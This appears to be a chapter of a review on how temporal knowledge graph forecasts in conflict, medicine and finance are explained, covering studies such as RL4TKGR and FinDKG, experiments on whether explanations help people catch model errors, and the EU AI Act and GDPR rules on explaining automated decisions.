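The gaps on wikidata and the long ICEWS dataset are harder to attribute to CountTRuCoLa's readability. EdgeReMIND, a memorisation method, beats CountTRuCoLa on both, so part of each gap probably comes from CountTRuCoLa's design. For example, Gastinger and colleagues made two choices to save computing time on the long ICEWS dataset. They left out the c-rules, which predict one named entity from an earlier fact about another, and they tried windows of only 50 and 100 days, although the data cover 28 years.

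## What do high-stakes uses need from an explanation, and do they get it?

Researchers have applied temporal knowledge graphs to conflict, medicine and finance, but the studies described here tested their forecasts on past data. None reports that anyone acted on a forecast.

### Three applications

In *Dynamic Representations of Global Crises*, Gastinger (2025) forecasts military actions and trade sanctions to anticipate the economic effects of conflict. In an earlier workshop paper of the same name, Gastinger, Steinert and colleagues combined records of political violence from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) with reports of trade measures. The 2025 results come from evaluating existing forecasting models on a graph of such data, and were not issued as warnings to a government or an aid organisation.

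In medicine, *Reinforcement Learning–Based Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Predicting Chronic Gastritis Diagnosis* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) forecasts diagnoses and prescriptions for patients with a long-term inflammation of the stomach lining. Its model, RL4TKGR, searches for paths much as TimeTraveler does. The records cover 17,906 patients and 38,360 visits from 2009 to 2022, all from one chief physician's practice at a Chinese hospital. The tests use the 772 patients with 4 visits, the 140 with 8 and the 54 with 12.

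For the largest group, the reported MRR is 0.517, compared with 0.433 for the best earlier model. This conflicts with the other reported results, in which the correct answer ranked first for 35.4 percent of queries, in the top three for 53.1 percent and in the top ten for 60.2 percent. Those percentages allow an MRR of at most 0.496, which assumes that the rest of the top three all ranked second, the rest of the top ten all ranked fourth and all other correct answers ranked eleventh. For the two smaller groups, the lead over the best earlier model is 0.014 and 0.021.

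The explanations are better than the accuracy figures. For one patient's third visit, RL4TKGR correctly ranked "chronic gastritis" first. It put a weight of 0.58 on a path through the two earlier visits, which had ended in the same diagnosis, and 0.42 on current symptoms such as abdominal distension. When Qu and colleagues set the weight on history to zero, the correct diagnosis fell to fourth place and the correct medicine fell from first to fifth. This shows that the forecast depended on the patient's history, but the test covered only one patient.

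The paper also describes the weight as adapting to the patient's current condition. But in its formula, the network computes the weight from the patient's trained vector, the type of question and the visit number, so a new symptom can't change it directly.

In *FinDKG*, a finance paper, Li and Sanna Passino (2024) used a language model to extract facts from about 400,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles and built a graph from them. At the end of each quarter, they trained a forecasting model on the previous three years and used it to predict which companies artificial intelligence would affect next. They simulated a portfolio of S&P 500 shares weighted by the model's scores. From June 2022 to December 2023, it returned 39.6 percent a year, compared with 18.6 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and 29.8 percent for one that tracks the Nasdaq-100. The test covers only 18 months, and the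 portfolio rose sharply around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the result is weak evidence about other periods or themes.

The model doesn't provide reasons for choosing a particular share, and even a full explanation of its score could mislead an investor. Li and Sanna Passino define the relation "impact" as a notable effect that may be positive or negative. The model could therefore rank a company highly because artificial intelligence threatened its business, and the portfolio would then include its shares.

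### What different people need to know

An explanation that helps a model's developer may be of little use to a patient. The table compares what three kinds of people need with what the readable models offer.

| Person | Questions | What a readable model offers |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst or clinician | Why does this answer rank above the next one? Did the events happen? What would change the ranking? | The rules or events behind each candidate, but not the original report or medical note |
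| Affected person | Which facts about me did you use, and are they right? Would correcting one have changed the decision? | A way to rerun the forecast with a fact corrected, but no account of how an official used the result |
| Auditor | Can I reproduce the forecast? How often is the system wrong, and for whom? | Rules and settings that reproduce the score, but usually only average accuracy over all queries |

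An analyst could get much of this from CountTRuCoLa's explanation tool. It produces a web page that lists the candidates with their rules and links to a plot of how each rule's confidence changes with time. Gastinger and colleagues suggest using the tool to debug and compare models, and to explain forecasts in real applications.

*Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (2025) criticises most models of health records for giving only coarse post-hoc explanations, such as attention weights or a ranking of features across all patients. These do little to help a clinician understand why a particular patient is likely to develop a disease.

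A single model can also have several explanations. *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* (Hancox, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents four ways to visualise how a patient's records affect one model's estimate of their five-year risk of needing a hip replacement. That model uses a temporal graph of clinical codes, not a knowledge graph. If two visualisations highlighted different records, a clinician would need to know which method produced each one and how well that method had performed in deletion tests.

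### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) makes the best-known argument against post-hoc explanations of opaque models. If an explanation matched the model in every case, Rudin argues, people could use the explanation as the model. If it matches in only 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

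Rudin also points to errors in the input. COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, takes more than a hundred items of information. A typing error in one of them can affect a person's liberty, and the person can't easily find the error without seeing the calculation. With a short list of rules, the person could check each item the rules use.

Rudin argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones on structured data with meaningful variables, although accuracy is the usual reason given for using them. Many different models tend to fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is interpretable. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces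 an opaque model to publish the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

On YAGO, the stricter rule would favour CountTRuCoLa or the Recurrency Baseline over an embedding model. It would not settle the choice on ICEWS14, where CHE-TKG is more accurate. The weaker rule would at least make the difference in accuracy public, and the organisation would have to explain why the extra correct answers justified losing the ability to trace them.

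In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, evidence that a treatment works matters more than an explanation of how. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that evidence that it helped patients justified its use. On this view, requiring an interpretable model could lead to more deaths if an opaque one were more accurate.

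Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, share Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanations of individual cases. But they recommend thorough testing of the model, including at other hospitals, as the main safeguard.

These objections are a good reason not to treat readability as proof of safety, but they don't yet justify using an opaque temporal graph model in a clinic. The case for aspirin depends on evidence from patients. Qu and colleagues have no results from a second hospital, and they say their prototype needs to be tested on new patients as they arrive (prospective validation) before clinicians use it.

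Another objection is that a very long list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, as Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A person can follow one of CountTRuCoLa's forecasts, but nobody can keep its tens of thousands of rules in mind and predict what the model will do in an unusual case.

### From a news report to a decision

Rudin's argument concerns the step from input to forecast, but mistakes also occur before and after it. *On the Evolution of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes the whole sequence for investment. Software extracts events from incoming news and adds them to a graph, a model predicts which companies the events will affect, and investors use the prediction to bet on a share rising or falling.

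The forecast about Alexis T. can illustrate the same sequence in politics, with an invented beginning and end:

1. A newspaper reports that Alexis T. is willing to meet Evangelos V.
2. Software turns the report into (Alexis T., express intent to meet, Evangelos V., step 330).
3. CountTRuCoLa applies its rule that such a statement often precedes a consultation. Evangelos V. comes first for step 334 with a score of 0.22.
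4. An embassy postpones its own meeting with Alexis T. because it expects the two politicians to hold talks that day.

The last step already contains a mistake. The embassy treated the answer as a forecast that Alexis T. will consult somebody at step 334, but that consultation is an assumption of the query, and the answer only predicts who the other party will be.

Recounting the cases behind a rule doesn't reveal events that were coded wrongly. Suppose event-coding software can't reliably distinguish "is willing to meet" from "is not willing to meet". Out of 100 events coded as an intent to meet, 80 are real and 20 are refusals. A consultation follows 40 of the real ones and 2 of the refusals. The rule's confidence is 42/100 = 0.42, although the true rate is 0.50 after a real statement and 0.10 after a refusal. An analyst who recounts the cases will get 0.42 again. To find the error, the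 analyst has to read the articles, because a quadruple doesn't include the sentence it came from.

A fact's date can be wrong too. Li and Sanna Passino date every fact by the day its article appeared, so a January article that mentions a December merger adds a merger dated January. Yadav, Prabhath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clinical Graph-JEPA* that extraction errors, missing relations and unclear timing in patient records can carry over into the systems that use them.

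**Duplicated events.** Newspapers may repeat the statement by Alexis T. on each of the next three days, and the software may record a new event each time. With the parameters from the earlier CountTRuCoLa example, a single event four days ago gives the rule a confidence of 0.138 for recency plus 0.005 for frequency, or about 0.14. Events on each of the last four days give it 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. The confidence has more than doubled although nothing new has happened. The explanation would accurately list four recent events, and an analyst would probably find it more convincing than one that lists a single event.

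Uneven news coverage can make countries that behave alike look different in the data. Suppose that in two countries, 40 percent of statements of intent lead to a consultation. Reporters cover 90 percent of events in the first country and 30 percent in the second, and coverage of one event doesn't depend on coverage of another. A recorded consultation then follows 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 percent of recorded statements in the first country and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent in the second. Politicians in the second country would look less likely to keep their word. Testing the model on later events wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test data have the same gaps.

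This is a known weakness of conflict data. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *GINA Military Methodological notes* (2026), which describe a dashboard of conflicts and arms trade, caution that reporting gaps and inconsistent definitions may limit comparisons between countries and periods. The dashboard only displays past data, but a forecasting model trained on such data would have the same limitation.

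A rule's confidence is calculated from the data the model learned it from, so it may not hold when conditions change. On average, the rules TLogic learned from 2005 to 2012 data worked almost as well on events from 2014 as newer rules did. But an individual rule can fail after a change of government or the start of a war. If a rule with a confidence of 0.57 had been right in only 6 of its last 30 cases, an analyst would need to see that recent record as well as the confidence.

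The gastritis study can't show how such changes affect its model's forecasts because it splits the data by visit number, not by date. The training data can include one patient's first three visits in 2022, while the test data includes another patient's fourth visit in 2010. The model may therefore have learned from prescriptions written years after the one it has to forecast. It has also trained on the earlier visits of every patient in the test.

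### Correlation read as cause

The wording in some papers makes it easy to mistake a rule for a cause. Liu and colleagues write that events are "usually triggered by previous events". In a case study caption, *Logic and Commonsense-Guided Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion* (2022) presents a mined rule as showing "causality among events". Han and colleagues use "causal" more narrowly, to mean that xERTE passes information only from earlier events to later ones. All three models find which events tend to precede others, but none tests what would happen if somebody prevented the earlier event.

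At the patient's third visit in the gastritis study, the physician prescribed the medicine that RL4TKGR had ranked first, and the symptoms later improved. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's ranking is plausible. But the model had learned what one physician tends to prescribe. The patient had already received the same medicine twice, was also given a second one, and might have improved without either. People who act on the forecast could easily take a high rank to mean that the medicine will probably work, when it means only that this physician will probably prescribe it.

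Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. If a warning leads mediators to prevent an attack, the attack never enters the data. The rule behind the warning then gets a lower confidence, even though the warning was useful.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An analyst who sees the reasons for a forecast might notice that the reasons are bad, but might also trust the forecast more just because it comes with reasons. Controlled experiments have found both effects, though the main ones didn't use temporal knowledge graph models.

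In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. People who saw a simple model's calculation were better at predicting its prices, but no better at following it when it was right. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the unusual features.

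In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The decisions people made with the AI's help were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw just the advice and a confidence score.

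Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) came closer to a high-stakes decision in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, where they asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases with chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps also showed what the model had responded to, such as irrelevant parts of the image, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level. The improvement from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, so they did not reliably reveal the bias.

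Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people had to find the exit of a maze with an AI system's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested exit much quicker to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

Unlike a maze's exit, a forecast's outcome can't be checked in advance. An analyst can confirm that a telephone call took place, but not that a consultation will follow. The maze result therefore suggests that explanations of forecasts could help people catch false evidence, but it gives less reason to expect that they would help people catch a bad inference from true evidence.

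None of these four experiments used a temporal knowledge graph, and it is still unknown whether seeing a rule, a path or a weighted subgraph makes an analyst better at rejecting wrong forecasts. The studies that did show people explanations of temporal graph forecasts didn't test this. In the xERTE survey, Han and colleagues showed their 53 respondents the correct answer along with the evidence, so there were no wrong forecasts to reject. The two annotators of GradXKG's heat maps rated how useful the explanations looked. Gastinger and colleagues list a user study of CountTRuCoLa as future work.

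### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws deal most directly with explanations of automated decisions. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which an auditor could use to reconstruct a forecast. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. None of these articles requires an inherently interpretable model.

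Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes using an AI system's output. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient could have no right to an explanation under it, even though the hospital must receive instructions for interpreting the output.

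Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the high-risk requirements would apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the current consolidated text for their deadlines.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

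The table shows how these rules would apply within the EU to conflict early warning, clinical prediction and two uses in finance.

| Use | AI Act | GDPR rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict early warning | Exempt if exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Otherwise, forecasts about states are not on the high-risk list, but assessing the risk posed by an individual migrant is | Relevant only if the forecast leads to a decision about an individual |
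| Clinical prediction | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if it sorts emergency patients by urgency | Apply if no clinician makes a real decision of their own, with extra limits on health data |
| Choosing shares | Not on the high-risk list | Normally not relevant, because the decision is about a company |
| Scoring a person's credit | High-risk, with a right to an explanation | Apply if the score largely determines whether the person gets a loan |

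In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. A nominal human check at the lender is therefore not enough to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025, the court considered what a company must tell someone who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company must explain, in a way the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For a forecast from a temporal knowledge graph model, that would be a counterfactual explanation, and the company would have to rerun the model with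 the changed data to know that the explanation was true.
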